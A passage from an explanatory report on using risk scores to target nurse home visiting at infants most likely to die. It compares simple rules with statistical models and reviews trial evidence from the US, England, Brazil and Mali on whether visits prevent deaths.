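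Simple rules also performed worse than a risk score in the United States. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* reports a relative risk of death from maltreatment of 5.5 for families selected by the Hello Baby score, compared with 2.8 to 3.3 for families selected by rules that used Medicaid status or teenage motherhood. Selecting families by poverty alone would also ignore much of the variation in risk. Washington's mortality model covered only Medicaid births, and risk still varied widely among them.

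### How much of the gain needs machine learning

Most of the improvement seems to come from using more facts, and less of it from better methods of combining them. In the sub-Saharan surveys, replacing wealth alone with a logistic regression on all the facts raised the share of deaths in the highest-risk tenth from 12% to 17%. Averaging four methods added another four points. The split was similar in Illinois, where the revised paper form accounted for somewhat over half of the improvement.

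In one home visiting programme, more complex models did not predict better than a simple one. MDRC, a US organisation that evaluates social programmes, worked with Child First, which sends clinicians to families with young children where a parent has mental health problems or the child's behaviour is a concern. The models predicted which families would leave the programme within 90 days, as 22% did. The team fitted them to 2,099 families who enrolled in 2017 and 2018, then tested them on 1,154 who enrolled in 2019. An ordinary regression on a short list of facts that staff already considered important had an AUC of 0.818. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.807 on the same facts. The most complex model used everything collected at intake, about a hundred variables, and had an AUC of 0.795, although it had scored best of the three on the data used to fit it.

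MDRC advised Child First against building any of the models into the programme. At the lowest cut-off, the regression flagged 339 families, of whom 155 left early, and missed another 64 who also left. MDRC judged this too many mistakes in both directions. That seems strict, because flagged families were more than twice as likely to leave as the average family, which would be accurate enough if the response were an extra phone call. Comparing the predictions with the visitors' own guesses about who would leave would settle the question, but MDRC had no record of those guesses. MDRC's later summary, *The Value of Predictive Analytics and Machine Learning*, reports the same pattern from two studies and notes that both had far less data than the industries where such methods do well.

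With more data, a simple rule still did nearly as well as a complex model for German jobseekers. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used records on 274,515 people to predict who would be out of work longest. A decision tree with four levels of questions found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than a far more elaborate model. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and caseworkers can read it and explain it to jobseekers. Birth records show a similar pattern, since birth weight alone identified two thirds of the deaths in the study of US certificates.

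### Rules built around staff and places

Milwaukee's health department used birth certificates to choose which newborns its nurses would visit. Fillmore, Michalski and colleagues (2002), in *Infant mortality risk factors from birth certificate data*, explain that the city was short of public health nurses and could visit no more than 1,500 newborns' homes. They matched birth and death certificates for 1998 to 2000 and calculated the relative risk of death for each fact on the birth certificate. To stay within 1,500 visits, they used only facts with a relative risk of at least 3.3.

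Birth to a teenage mother who already had two or more children qualified (relative risk 6.9), as did transfer to intensive care (4.5), an Apgar score of 8 or less at five minutes (3.7), alcohol use in pregnancy (3.4), and low birth weight combined with smoking (3.3). Twins, a short gap between pregnancies, a previous infant death, and smoking when the baby's weight was normal did not qualify.

Fillmore and colleagues left out infants who died before discharge, because no nurse could have visited them at home. Most of the larger and more recent studies don't exclude these deaths, though for a home visiting service doing so probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. The Milwaukee rule is weak because it rests on small numbers. The plausible range for the teenage mothers' relative risk ran from 1.7 to 27.6, so the data could hardly distinguish a modest increase in risk from an enormous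 one. A rule that includes every factor above a cutoff will include some and exclude others by chance. A previous child's death did not meet the cutoff in Milwaukee, but Hazlett's regression models retained it more often than any other factor.

Michigan used death records to decide where to look for families. McKane, Lyon-Callo and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the excess risk of infant mortality based on race/ethnicity*, studied the nine counties where about 80% of the state's infant deaths occur. The rate there was 9.2 deaths per 1,000 births in 2007 to 2009. As an attainable standard they took Michigan mothers aged 20 or over with more than a high school education, whose rate was 5.8. Then they divided the gap among racial and ethnic groups with a standard formula. For each group,

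excess = (average of the two death rates × difference in the group's share of births) + (average of the two shares × difference in the group's death rates)

where each pair is the county's figure and the standard population's. Black infants accounted for almost all of the gap across the nine counties together. In one, County F, Hispanic infants accounted for 87% of it, although their death rate (7.9) was about half that of Black infants there (14.7). The local health department confirmed that Hispanic infant deaths were a growing problem. The local programme then worked with health centres that serve the Hispanic community and looked for visitors who spoke Spanish.

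However, the formula can attribute excess deaths to a group just because it makes up a larger share of births than in the standard population, even if its death rate is no higher. About three quarters of the Hispanic excess in County F came from this effect. Michigan used the result only to guide outreach, where this does less harm. McKane and colleagues say that enrolling families on the basis of race could raise concerns about discrimination, even where the risk is real.

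Ranking places also means choosing between totals and rates. Illinois faced this choice when it reviewed its list of counties. To cut the number of adverse births in the state, it would put most of its money into Cook County, which contains Chicago, but to stop any county's rate from climbing too high, it would spread the money to smaller counties.

Whether targeting areas can work better than targeting individuals depends partly on how many places a programme has. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals works better only when areas differ little from one another and the budget is large. When need is concentrated in a few areas, a small programme can fill its places there without collecting data on individuals. Evidence from practice is mixed. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar,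 Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a study of eviction prevention in which targeting individuals clearly worked better than targeting neighbourhoods. They also cite a study of Wisconsin schools, where warning systems could deliver much of their value without predicting anything about individual pupils.

Individual risk scores probably have a greater advantage over simpler rules in predicting infant deaths after birth than during pregnancy. Mississippi's infant mortality rate is three times New Hampshire's, and scores from early pregnancy rank women only slightly better than guessing, so a list of counties plus a short form may work as well as a score for a service that starts in pregnancy. After birth, when the baby's weight and condition are on file, a list of counties is very unlikely to predict deaths from all causes as well as an individual score.

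### Why most deaths can fall outside the high-risk group

Even the combined model in sub-Saharan Africa left 79% of deaths outside the tenth of births with the highest predicted risk, which is compatible with the model working well. In the earlier example of 100,000 births and 6,000 deaths, the 10,000 births in the top tenth would include 1,260 deaths, or 126 per 1,000. The other 90,000 births would include 4,740 deaths, or 53 per 1,000. Babies outside the top tenth are less than half as likely to die, but there are nine times as many of them.

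The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern in the 1980s, in which many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. It became known as the prevention paradox. His example was Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall. Rose concluded that lowering everyone's risk a little can prevent more disease than treating the people at highest risk.

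It does not hold everywhere. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient if most cases arise within it. Once the baby is born, US infant deaths as a whole fit this pattern. Foo and Chang's simple model identified 1.4% of births that accounted for half of them. But the deaths a home visitor might prevent are spread more widely. The 9% of births that the US certificate model flagged accounted for 48% of deaths after the first month, and only 30% of deaths in the group of causes that includes sudden infant death.

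Those figures allow a rough comparison of targeted and universal services. A county with 10,000 births a year would have about 20 deaths after the first month, and flagging 900 families would capture about 10 of them. Suppose that intensive visits to those 900 families prevent one death in five, which saves two infants a year. A brief visit to all 10,000 families, half as effective, would also save two. The universal service would be cheaper overall only if each brief visit cost less than about an eleventh as much as the intensive service for one family. These prevention rates are invented, and only trials can supply real ones.

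In a simulation of cash transfers in Ethiopia, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues found that a small budget did the most good as large payments to few households. Above a certain budget, the best policy switched abruptly to smaller payments for many. Home visiting could follow the same pattern, but the benefits of nurse visits are harder to model than those of cash.

A service can also combine the two approaches. McKane and colleagues refer to proportionate universalism, the idea that everyone should get a service but its intensity should rise with disadvantage. England's health visiting service follows this approach. Clery describes three required contacts for every family in the baby's first year, and more for families with greater needs. The universal contacts could also provide the information about sleep and smoking that birth certificates lack.

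### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spare could improve its score or hire another nurse. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo worked out when each does more to find the people who are worst off. They measure a system's value by recall, and they compare the two options with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = (gain in recall from more places) / (gain in recall from better prediction)

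Adding places is a better use of the agency's money than improving the prediction if the ratio exceeds the cost of the extra places divided by the cost of the better prediction. For example, if adding places would reach twice as many additional people as improving the prediction, it is worth up to twice the cost.

With a simple statistical model, they proved that a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal increase in accuracy under a wide range of conditions. This holds when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in need. Better prediction helps more when the existing predictions are nearly useless or nearly perfect. The results from the German records were consistent with this. The model there explained 15% of the variation in time out of work, and about 15%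 of jobseekers stayed unemployed for more than a year. To reach three quarters of that group, the agency would have needed places for about 40% of all jobseekers. An earlier theoretical paper, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), found that the advantage of adding places is even greater when the outcome is yes or no and places are scarce, unless adding them costs several orders of magnitude more than improving predictions.

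Neither result carries over directly to infant deaths. Fewer than 1% of US infants die, well below the 3% at which the proof begins, and a home visiting programme can have more places than there are deaths, as in the invented county with 500 places and 50 deaths. But the African results can be used to calculate the ratio for infant deaths in one case. An agency that uses wealth to fill places for a tenth of births reaches 12% of the deaths. Doubling the places raises that to 24%, a gain of 12 points. Keeping the same number of places and switching to the combined model raises it to 21%, a gain of nine. The ratio is 12/9, or about 1.3, so doubling the programme would be the better purchase only if it cost less than 1.3 times as much as the model. It would almost certainly cost far more, since every extra place needs a nurse's time, while scoring 10,000 births costs little more than scoring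 1,000. The model's gain is this large because it replaces a crude rule. Switching from the logistic regression to the combined model adds only four points.

The top tenth of Washington's risk scores contained about 55% of the deaths, and the second tenth contained about 16%. This suggests that doubling the number of places would add much less benefit than the first set provided. But there is no obvious way to improve the model instead, because the state had already linked most of the records it could.

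These calculations give every death found the same weight. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues show that this kind of choice can change the best way to divide a budget. In Ethiopia, they compared spending on transfers with spending on the household surveys needed to predict poverty. The best plan expanded both together when they counted the number of poor households reached, but it spent much of the early money on surveys when they gave more weight to the poorest. An agency planning home visits faces a similar choice. A score that includes birth weight looks like an excellent purchase if the agency counts all infant deaths, but the score finds far fewer of the deaths that a visitor could prevent. Counting only those deaths strengthens the case for spending the next dollar on a nurse.

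## Trials and natural experiments on whether home visiting prevents deaths

Hiring more nurses, or choosing better which families they visit, saves infants only if the visits prevent deaths. Researchers have run randomised trials of nurse home visiting since the late 1970s, but most of the evidence on deaths comes from trials designed to measure more common outcomes, such as birth weight and injuries.

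### The Memphis trial

The most encouraging US result comes from the second of three early trials of Nurse-Family Partnership, in Memphis, Tennessee. Between June 1990 and August 1991, researchers enrolled 1,138 women who had no previous live births and at least two of three disadvantages: being unmarried, having less than 12 years of education, or having no job. About 92% of the women were Black and 64% were 18 or younger.

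A computer randomly assigned the women to one of four levels of service. Everyone got free transport to prenatal appointments, and 514 women also got checks on their child's development up to the age of two. Another 228 women got both of these and the full nursing programme, which averaged 7 visits before the birth and 26 after it. Of the two smaller groups, one got only transport and the other got transport and nurse visits that ended soon after the birth. The nurses' guidelines cover safe sleep, such as putting babies on their backs, and hazards in the home.

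Two decades later, Olds, Kitzman and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Home Visiting by Nurses on Maternal and Child Mortality*, looked up the families in the National Death Index, the US register of deaths. They compared 217 children from the full programme with 489 whose mothers had only the transport and the checks. Nine of the 489 had died of sudden infant death syndrome, unintentional injury or homicide, which the researchers classed as preventable. None of the visited children had died of these causes. The estimated rates of preventable death by age 20 were 1.6% without visits and 0.0% with them. If visits made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time (P = .04), just inside the conventional 5% limit for statistical significance. Deaths from all causes numbered 14 in the comparison group and 2 in the visited group, a difference that was not significant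 (P = .11).

The result depends on a few children. If the visited children had died of preventable causes at the control group's rate, about four of them would have died. Nine deaths spread at random over all 706 children would all fall in the control group about 4% of the time. Even one death from a preventable cause among the visited children would have made the result non-significant, because chance would then produce a split at least as favourable to the nurses about 14% of the time.

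The count also covers deaths up to age 20, including any from accidents and homicides, so it is not a measure of infant mortality. Some of the same advice could still plausibly prevent deaths in infancy.

Olds and colleagues had not planned to test for an effect on deaths, because they expected too few. Over 21 years, 3.7% of the mothers without nurse visits died, compared with 0.4% of those whose visits ended soon after the birth and 2.2% of those who had the full programme. A programme that prevents deaths should not work better when it stops two years early, and Olds and colleagues attribute the lower death rate in the shorter programme to chance. They are probably right, but if so, chance could also have produced the children's result.

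Some features of the study make its result more credible. Deaths are hard to misreport, and the researchers traced all but two of the 708 children born alive in the groups they compared. They did not count deaths from extreme prematurity as preventable, although these occurred only in the control group and counting them would have widened the gap. The result also fits an earlier finding from the same trial that visited children spent fewer days in hospital with injuries. However, Olds founded Nurse-Family Partnership, and his research centre had a contract with it.

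### All three early trials together

The next step was to look at the other two early trials. One enrolled 400 women in and around Elmira, a semi-rural part of New York State, from 1978. The other enrolled 735 women in Denver in 1994 and 1995, and gave some of them visits from paraprofessionals instead of nurses. Women in both trials were less disadvantaged than those in Memphis, according to *Extending the Analysis of Nurse Family Partnership on Maternal and Child Mortality* (Donelan-McCall, 2022). In Elmira, for example, 62% were unmarried, compared with 98% in Memphis.

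Donelan-McCall, Knudtson and Olds (2021), in *Maternal and Child Mortality*, registered their analysis plan in advance this time. They analysed Memphis separately, combined Elmira with Denver, and followed the Memphis families for about 25 years. Adding Memphis children whom the 2014 study had left out for lack of identifying information raised the number of children from 706 to 1,076. The gap in preventable deaths in Memphis remained but was no longer statistically significant (P = .09).

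*Nurse Home Visits for Low-Income Expectant Mothers Show Promising Results* (Pieters, 2021), a news article from the University of Colorado, where the researchers work, emphasised the signs in this analysis of fewer deaths among both mothers and children. Reviewers at Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the research, call the study well conducted in *Impact of the Nurse Family Partnership on Maternal and Child Mortality*, but report that none of its four main results was significant. The four results covered deaths of mothers from all causes and deaths of children from preventable causes, each measured in Memphis and in the combined sample. Death rates were slightly lower among visited families on all four.

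The reviewers' reading better describes what the analysis established, but the samples were large enough to detect only differences of two to three percentage points or more. The 2014 study reported a preventable death rate of 1.6% in the Memphis control group, so even a programme that prevented all of those deaths would have had an effect too small to detect reliably. The lack of statistical significance is therefore weak evidence against an effect.

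### South Carolina

South Carolina has since run a much larger trial, which tested the same programme in the form a state would buy. The state arranged for Medicaid to pay for the programme to expand from 500 or 600 families a year to about 1,200. Most of the details here come from *Randomized Evaluation of the Nurse Family Partnership in South Carolina*, by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes. Between April 2016 and March 2020, nurses enrolled 5,670 women who were expecting a first child, were less than 28 weeks pregnant and qualified for Medicaid. Software on the nurses' tablets randomly assigned two thirds of them to the programme and the rest to usual care. About 55% of the women were Black.

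The nurses offered up to 15 visits during pregnancy, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The women received about nine on average, according to the health policy news organisation Tradeoffs (2022).

The visits did not improve birth outcomes. The researchers counted a birth as adverse if the baby was preterm, low in weight or small for its gestational age, or died around the time of birth. That happened to 26.9% of the women offered visits and 26.1% of those in usual care. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.1 percentage points fewer adverse births to 3.1 points more. The groups also did not differ on any of the four components, stays in intensive care, the number of prenatal appointments or the use of recommended tests. Tradeoffs reports that infant mortality did not differ either.

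The researchers also looked at the women they judged most vulnerable, who were under 19, had not finished high school or had mental health difficulties. The visits had no detectable effect on their births or prenatal care. Nor did they help Black women, whose rate of adverse births in usual care was 31.6%. This is evidence against the idea that the programme failed only because it reached too many women who did not need it. But the vulnerable group was defined by a checklist, which is a crude substitute for ranking women by their predicted risk.

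Results up to the child's second birthday came out in 2025. The main outcome combined death, major injury and signs of possible abuse or neglect, as recorded in medical claims and other state files. It occurred in 27.3% of children in the visited group and 26.8% in usual care, with a confidence interval for the difference from 2.3 points lower to 3.0 points higher, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Study* (2025). Visited children were less likely to go to an emergency department, by 2.9 percentage points from a base of 72.8%. They were no more likely to get recommended check-ups or preventive care.

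The trial provides strong evidence about birth outcomes but weak evidence about deaths after the family goes home. The largest reduction in adverse births consistent with the data is 2.1 points from 26.1%, or about 8%. Two thirds of US infants who die were born preterm, so visits that barely change the number of preterm births cannot prevent many deaths by reducing prematurity. The measure at age two is less helpful because deaths are a small part of it. At the national rate, infant deaths would account for about half a percentage point of the 26.8%, so preventing a fifth of them would lower the total by only a tenth of a point. Nurses could also raise the recorded total by persuading parents to have injuries checked.

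J-PAL reports that participants had greater health and social needs than eligible women who never enrolled, but also made more use of prenatal care and food assistance. One possible reason for the results is therefore that the programme recruited women who were already getting much of what a nurse would have arranged. If so, the results are weak evidence about families who are out of contact with services, the ones an agency might hope to find with a risk score.

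### England

The English version of the programme, Family Nurse Partnership, has had a similar record. The Building Blocks trial enrolled 1,618 first-time mothers aged 19 or under in 2009 and 2010. By the child's second birthday, the visits had made no difference to the trial's four main outcomes: smoking in late pregnancy, birth weight, the timing of a second pregnancy, and the child's emergency attendances and admissions. Robling, Lugg-Widger and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse-led home-visitation programme for first-time mothers in reducing maltreatment*, followed the children to age seven through school, hospital and social care records. Visited children were no less likely to have been classed as in need by social services (odds ratio 0.98), though they did slightly better at school.

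Building Blocks cannot show whether home visiting prevents deaths, because the researchers withdrew families after a fetal or infant death, and the follow-up to age seven treated any later death as a loss of contact. The trial does document well the other care that families received. Women in usual care saw a midwife about 11 times on average. In the 18 months after the birth, they had about five home visits and six clinic appointments with health visitors, who are public health nurses. Women in the programme had as many midwife contacts and home visits from health visitors, but less than one clinic appointment on average, so the family nurses partly replaced a service that everyone was already receiving.

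Cavallaro, Gilbert and colleagues (2024), in *Intensive home visiting for adolescent mothers in the Family Nurse Partnership*, came closer to having a sample large enough to detect an effect on deaths. They linked hospital, school and social care records for 130,415 mothers who gave birth between 2010 and 2019, including 31,260 who had joined the programme, and matched each participant with a similar mother from the same area who had not joined. If 6 in 1,000 babies in the comparison group had died, a study of that size would probably have detected a fall of a little over a quarter. The researchers planned to examine deaths but could not, because their data sources disagreed too much about which children had died.

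The programme showed little benefit on other outcomes. Mothers in the programme were less likely to have another baby within 18 months (8.4% against 9.3%), but their children were more likely to be admitted to hospital for an injury or possible maltreatment by age two (6.6% against 5.7%). Visits are unlikely to cause injuries. The nurses may have encouraged parents to seek care, or the programme may have enrolled families with problems that did not appear in the records. Visited mothers were also more likely to have babies with low birth weight, which suggests that matching did not remove all the differences between the groups.

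### Visits for everyone in Durham

Family Connects, in Durham, North Carolina, was a much lighter service for families of any income. In a trial covering 4,777 births over 18 months from July 2009, it offered nurse visits to families of babies born on even dates, while families of babies born on odd dates got usual care. Nurses visited one to three times in the first month, worked out what each family needed and connected it to local services. Visited families had 59% fewer infant emergency care episodes, according to the review *Use of Social Determinants of Health Screening among Primary Health Care Nurses*. JTG Foundation's *Nurse home visiting program reduces child maltreatment and emergency care usage* reports that by age five, maltreatment investigations and emergency care use were each about a third lower.

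These effects are larger than those of the intensive programme in South Carolina or England, but none is an effect on deaths. At the national rate, about five babies in Durham's usual-care group would have died between one month and one year of age, too few for the trial to show whether visits prevented any deaths.

Emergency care use is also a poor proxy for infant deaths. It fell a lot in Durham, fell slightly in South Carolina and rose in the English cohort. It can rise because a nurse taught parents to recognise a sick baby or fall because a family found a regular doctor, and neither change has a fixed relation to the number of deaths.

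### Places where more infants died

The large effects on survival come from other times and countries. Danish towns introduced nurse home visits to infants at different dates between 1937 and 1949, so the economist Miriam Wüst compared towns that had started with towns that had not. She estimated that the visits saved 5 to 8 lives per 1,000 births. That is about as large as the US infant mortality rate today, so no US programme could match it. *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (Martin-Bassols, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) cites her work among several studies that found better infant survival after the Nordic countries introduced such programmes.

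Martin-Bassols and colleagues studied a much broader reform, the creation of Britain's National Health Service in July 1948. Before then, the existing schemes for free care covered almost no pregnant women or pre-school children. They compared babies born just before and just after the service began, and estimate that it cut infant mortality by 17%, or 6.5 deaths per 1,000 births. In the large towns, deaths from diarrhoea among children under two fell by 34%. The reform covered hospitals, doctors and medicines as well as nurses, so the study cannot isolate the effect of home visits, but it does show how many infants a health service can save when families previously had little care.

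One reason home visits could be more effective in such places is that preventing the same proportion of deaths saves more lives where more infants die. Infant mortality in Britain before the reform must have been about 38 per 1,000 births, since a fall of 6.5 per 1,000 was a 17% reduction. Preventing a fifth of deaths would save about eight infants per 1,000 births at that rate, but only one where the rate is 5 per 1,000.

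Where mothers get little other care, home visits can also prevent a larger proportion of deaths. A visiting nurse may be the only person to advise a mother with no doctor on safe feeding, whereas nurses in the English programme added to a dozen or more contacts with midwives and health visitors. The effect also depends on the causes of death, because advice and early referral can stop a baby dying of diarrhoea. Cavallaro and colleagues suggest that better usual care explains some of the difference between the English results and the early US ones. They also note that the English programme selected mothers mainly by age, while the US trials added criteria such as poverty and unemployment.

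**Boa Vista.** A recent study found a striking effect in Boa Vista, a city in northern Brazil where conditions were in between. The programme sent trained visitors, who were not nurses, to low-income and other vulnerable families every two weeks from late pregnancy, with three visits in the baby's first month. The visitors used a checklist of warning signs at each visit. Other neighbourhoods got group meetings on the same topics. The researchers drew lots to decide when each neighbourhood would start, and those still waiting served as controls.

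*Survive and Thrive in Brazil* (Brentani, Loss and colleagues, 2026) used the city's records of 77,310 births from 2010 to 2020, when neonatal deaths averaged 8.3 per 1,000. Home visits reduced the risk of neonatal death by 42% (risk ratio 0.58, confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93), or by 51% after adjusting for mothers' characteristics and neighbourhood trends. Group meetings had no significant effect, but attendance was low, with only 12% of caregivers going to more than five.

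That effect is probably too large to take at face value. The ratio covers every birth in the visited neighbourhoods, including births to families outside the programme. About 3,460 pregnant women enrolled, and the visited neighbourhoods had 7,220 births in the main phase, so participants accounted for less than half. Even if they were poor enough to account for 60% of the expected deaths, deaths among them would have had to fall by 70% to produce an overall fall of 42%. That is a lot to expect from fortnightly conversations and a checklist. The pandemic also forced the visitors to replace home visits with WhatsApp contact in 2020.

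The published counts raise a second doubt. Brentani and colleagues say that most of the benefit came after the first week, when parents' behaviour matters more than hospital care. The table separates deaths in the first week from those later in the first month.

| Neighbourhoods | Births | First-week deaths | Per 1,000 births | Later neonatal deaths | Per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme yet | 65,567 | 456 | 7.0 | 106 | 1.6 |
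| Home visits | 7,220 | 41 | 5.7 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Group meetings | 3,876 | 38 | 9.8 | 2 | 0.5 |

Later deaths were about as rare where there were only poorly attended meetings as where there were visits. With four deaths in one group and two in the other, this could be chance. But the same pattern would also appear if something else in the city, such as better hospital care, had reduced these deaths since the early 2010s, because most of the births without a programme were earlier. The regression adjusts for year of birth, which should remove some of this problem. A modest benefit is plausible, but a 42% fall would need confirming elsewhere.

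Of the trials here, only the one in Mali had enough deaths to rule out a moderate effect, and it found no such effect. Liu, Treleaven and colleagues (2024), in *Home visits versus fixed-site care by community health workers and child survival*, randomly divided 137 groups of villages in a poor rural district. In half of them, paid health workers tried to visit every household at least twice a month to look for sick children. In the other half, the same kind of worker offered the same care at a fixed post in the community. The workers tested for malaria, treated malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia, and referred the sickest children to a health centre.

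Over three years, 909 children under five died in villages where workers made visits and 827 in villages where they did not. The death rate per child-year was 1.02 times as high with visits as without (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19), so the data are hard to reconcile with visits preventing more than about 12% of deaths. Only a quarter of the children in the visited villages got the planned two visits in the month before a survey, but an analysis restricted to families who received the planned service gave almost the same ratio.

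Mortality fell in both groups, from 148 deaths per 1,000 births in the three years before the trial to 55 during it. Before the trial began, the organisers had removed all charges, improved the local health centres and placed a worker within about a kilometre of the average home. Liu and colleagues think those changes may explain the fall, although no villages went without them for comparison. The trial thus separates two explanations for larger effects, a high death rate and poor access to care. Mali's death rate was about as high as any in the world, but visits added nothing to care that both groups could already get free and close to home.

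The value of a service seems to depend on what a family would otherwise get, which risk scores for death don't measure. The babies in the Memphis trial were born before the US campaign to put babies to sleep on their backs, when other sources of advice on safe sleep were weaker. A nurse may therefore have had more to add than in South Carolina in 2018.

### How many families a trial would need

The number of families a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the researchers expect to reduce it. The standard formula for two groups of equal size is

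n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of families in each group, p₁ is the death rate without the service and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

If visits cut infant mortality from 5 deaths per 1,000 to 4, which would be an excellent result, then p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.004. The bracket is 0.008959 and the square of the difference is 0.000001, so n is about 70,000 families in each group, or 140,000 in total.

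A trial needs that many families because the number of deaths varies by chance. With 70,000 families in each group, the expected number of deaths would be 350 without visits and 280 with them, a gap of 70. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such counts by about 25 (the square root of 630, the total deaths). A gap of 70 is nearly three times that, so chance alone would rarely produce it. With 7,000 families in each group, the expected gap would be 7 and the typical chance variation would be about 8.

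The table applies the formula to other cases, all with a fifth fewer deaths among the families who accept visits.

| Deaths counted | Rate per 1,000 without and with the service | Families per group |
|---|---|---|
| All infant deaths, everyone accepts visits | 5.0 and 4.0 | 70,000 |
| All infant deaths, half accept visits | 5.0 and 4.5 | 297,000 |
| US deaths after the first 28 days, everyone accepts | 1.87 and 1.49 | 189,000 |
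| All infant deaths in the top tenth of Washington's risk scores | 16.2 and 13.0 | 21,000 |

Take-up matters because a good trial compares all families offered the service with all those not offered it. If half the families offered it decline, the difference between the groups halves, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many families.

The last row suggests that enrolling only the tenth of Medicaid births in Washington State with the highest risk scores would cut the trial to less than a third of the size. It would still need 42,000 families, and that tenth is only about 4,300 births a year, so enrolment would take almost ten years.

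Even that estimate is optimistic, because a home visitor cannot prevent a fifth of the deaths in a group that includes so many very sick newborns. If a third of the deaths in the top tenth came after the first month, as they do nationally, the death rate that visits could reduce would be 5.4 per 1,000, and the trial would need about 65,000 families in each group. Most of the reduction in trial size from using the score would disappear. The share of deaths after the first month is probably below a third in the top tenth, so the trial would need to be even larger.

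These numbers limit what anyone can conclude from the existing trials. The South Carolina trial had birth-to-age-two data on 3,295 children in the visited group and 1,637 in usual care. At the national rate, about 18 and 9 of them would die as infants if visits had no effect. If the trial had recorded exactly those numbers, the confidence interval would run from visits cutting infant deaths by more than half to visits more than doubling them. The finding of no difference in infant mortality is therefore compatible with a very good programme and does not prove that nurse visits fail to save infants.

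Small samples also weaken claims that visits save infants, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance when a study is too small. In Memphis, the result would not have been significant if there had been any preventable deaths in the visited group. Boa Vista's researchers calculated a 77% chance of detecting a 35% fall in neonatal deaths. A fall of a fifth would usually have gone undetected, so a significant result from that design is likely to overstate the true effect, even if the effect is real.

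Even pooled, the trials are too small to detect a fall from 5 deaths per 1,000 to 4. That would take 140,000 women, and Elmira, Memphis, Denver, South Carolina and the English trial together enrolled about 9,600, or 7% of that number. Natural experiments can be large enough, but they need a place that introduced visits in stages and kept reliable records of who died. The English cohort lacked reliable death records.

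The US federal programme serves roughly 75,000 families. A trial that randomly assigned that many families to home visiting and an equal number to a control group would be just large enough to detect a 20% reduction in infant deaths from all causes. It would need to be more than twice as large to detect a 20% reduction in infant deaths after the first month.

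## Studies of whether high-risk families gain most

A risk score directs home visiting places to the families whose infants are most likely to die, but this saves the most lives only if those families also gain the most from the visits. No home visiting trial in a rich country has been big enough to show this for infant deaths, since none could reliably detect even an average effect. Researchers have therefore looked for the pattern in other services, such as food aid and birth companions, and in outcomes more common than death.

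### Risk and expected benefit

Four numbers determine how many deaths a service prevents:

deaths averted = places × take-up × risk × proportional reduction

Here "places" means the number of families offered the service, and "take-up" is the share who accept. "Risk" is the rate at which their infants would die without the service, and the "proportional reduction" is the fraction of those deaths that the service prevents. A risk score ranks families by risk alone, but ranking them by expected benefit requires the treatment effect, which is risk multiplied by the proportional reduction.

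A hypothetical example shows how far the two rankings can diverge. Suppose 1,000 families accept places, and their infants die at a rate of 16.2 per 1,000, as in the top tenth of Washington's scores. Many of these infants are very sick newborns, so suppose that visits prevent only 2% of the deaths. The service then prevents 1,000 × 0.0162 × 0.02 ≈ 0.3 deaths. If the same places went to families with a rate of 5 per 1,000, and visits prevented 20% of the deaths, the service would prevent one death, about three times as many despite the lower risk.

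If visits prevented the same fraction of deaths in both groups, the high-risk families would gain 3.2 times as much and the two rankings would agree. The high-risk group still gains more as long as its proportional reduction is at least 31% of the other group's, such as 6.2% against 20%. The case for a risk score therefore depends on how fast the proportional reduction falls as risk rises. The high-risk group's gain also shrinks if its families decline visits more often, although an agency can limit the loss by offering declined places to the next family on the list.

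The invented figures probably understate the value of risk scores. In Saravanou's study of US birth certificates, about 12.5 per 1,000 flagged infants died after the first month, compared with about 2.3 per 1,000 of all births. If visits prevented a fifth of these deaths whether or not a family was flagged, visiting 1,000 families would save 2.5 infants among flagged families and 0.5 among families chosen at random. Using the score would save fewer infants than choosing at random only if visits were less than a fifth as effective for flagged families. That is possible, because some of the flagged infants who died never left hospital and others had conditions a visitor cannot treat.

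### A linked database in Allegheny County

One project set out to match mothers to services using both risk and benefit. In 2016 the Richard King Mellon Foundation funded a collaboration in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh. According to Magee-Womens Research Institute's *Community Collaborators Digging Deeper to Solve High Infant Mortality* (2017), the University of Pittsburgh received $725,000 and RAND, a US research organisation, received $640,000. The university would predict each infant's risk of dying, and RAND would estimate which services worked for which mothers. Evan Peet, who led RAND's team, wanted clinicians to be able to match each patient with a service that suited her, early enough for it to help. The partners planned to try the finished tool in a hospital outpatient clinic. (Hello Baby, which scores families in the same county, is a separate project.)

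The researchers linked 155,218 births from 2003 to 2013 to other records about the same mothers and infants. The county health department supplied birth and death certificates, and UPMC, a large hospital system, supplied diagnoses, prescriptions, blood tests and ultrasound measurements. The county's human services department provided records of housing assistance and addiction treatment. The researchers also added records of which mothers had taken part in programmes such as Nurse-Family Partnership, and local data on poverty and air quality.

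Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had good health services but wide racial gaps in birth outcomes. Schultz, Lovejoy and Peet (2022) found in *Tackling Persistent and Large Disparities in Birth Outcomes in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania* that Black infants died at 3.25 times the rate of white infants. They were also 1.88 times as likely to have low birth weight and 1.49 times as likely to be born preterm.

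### How the team estimated who benefits from food aid

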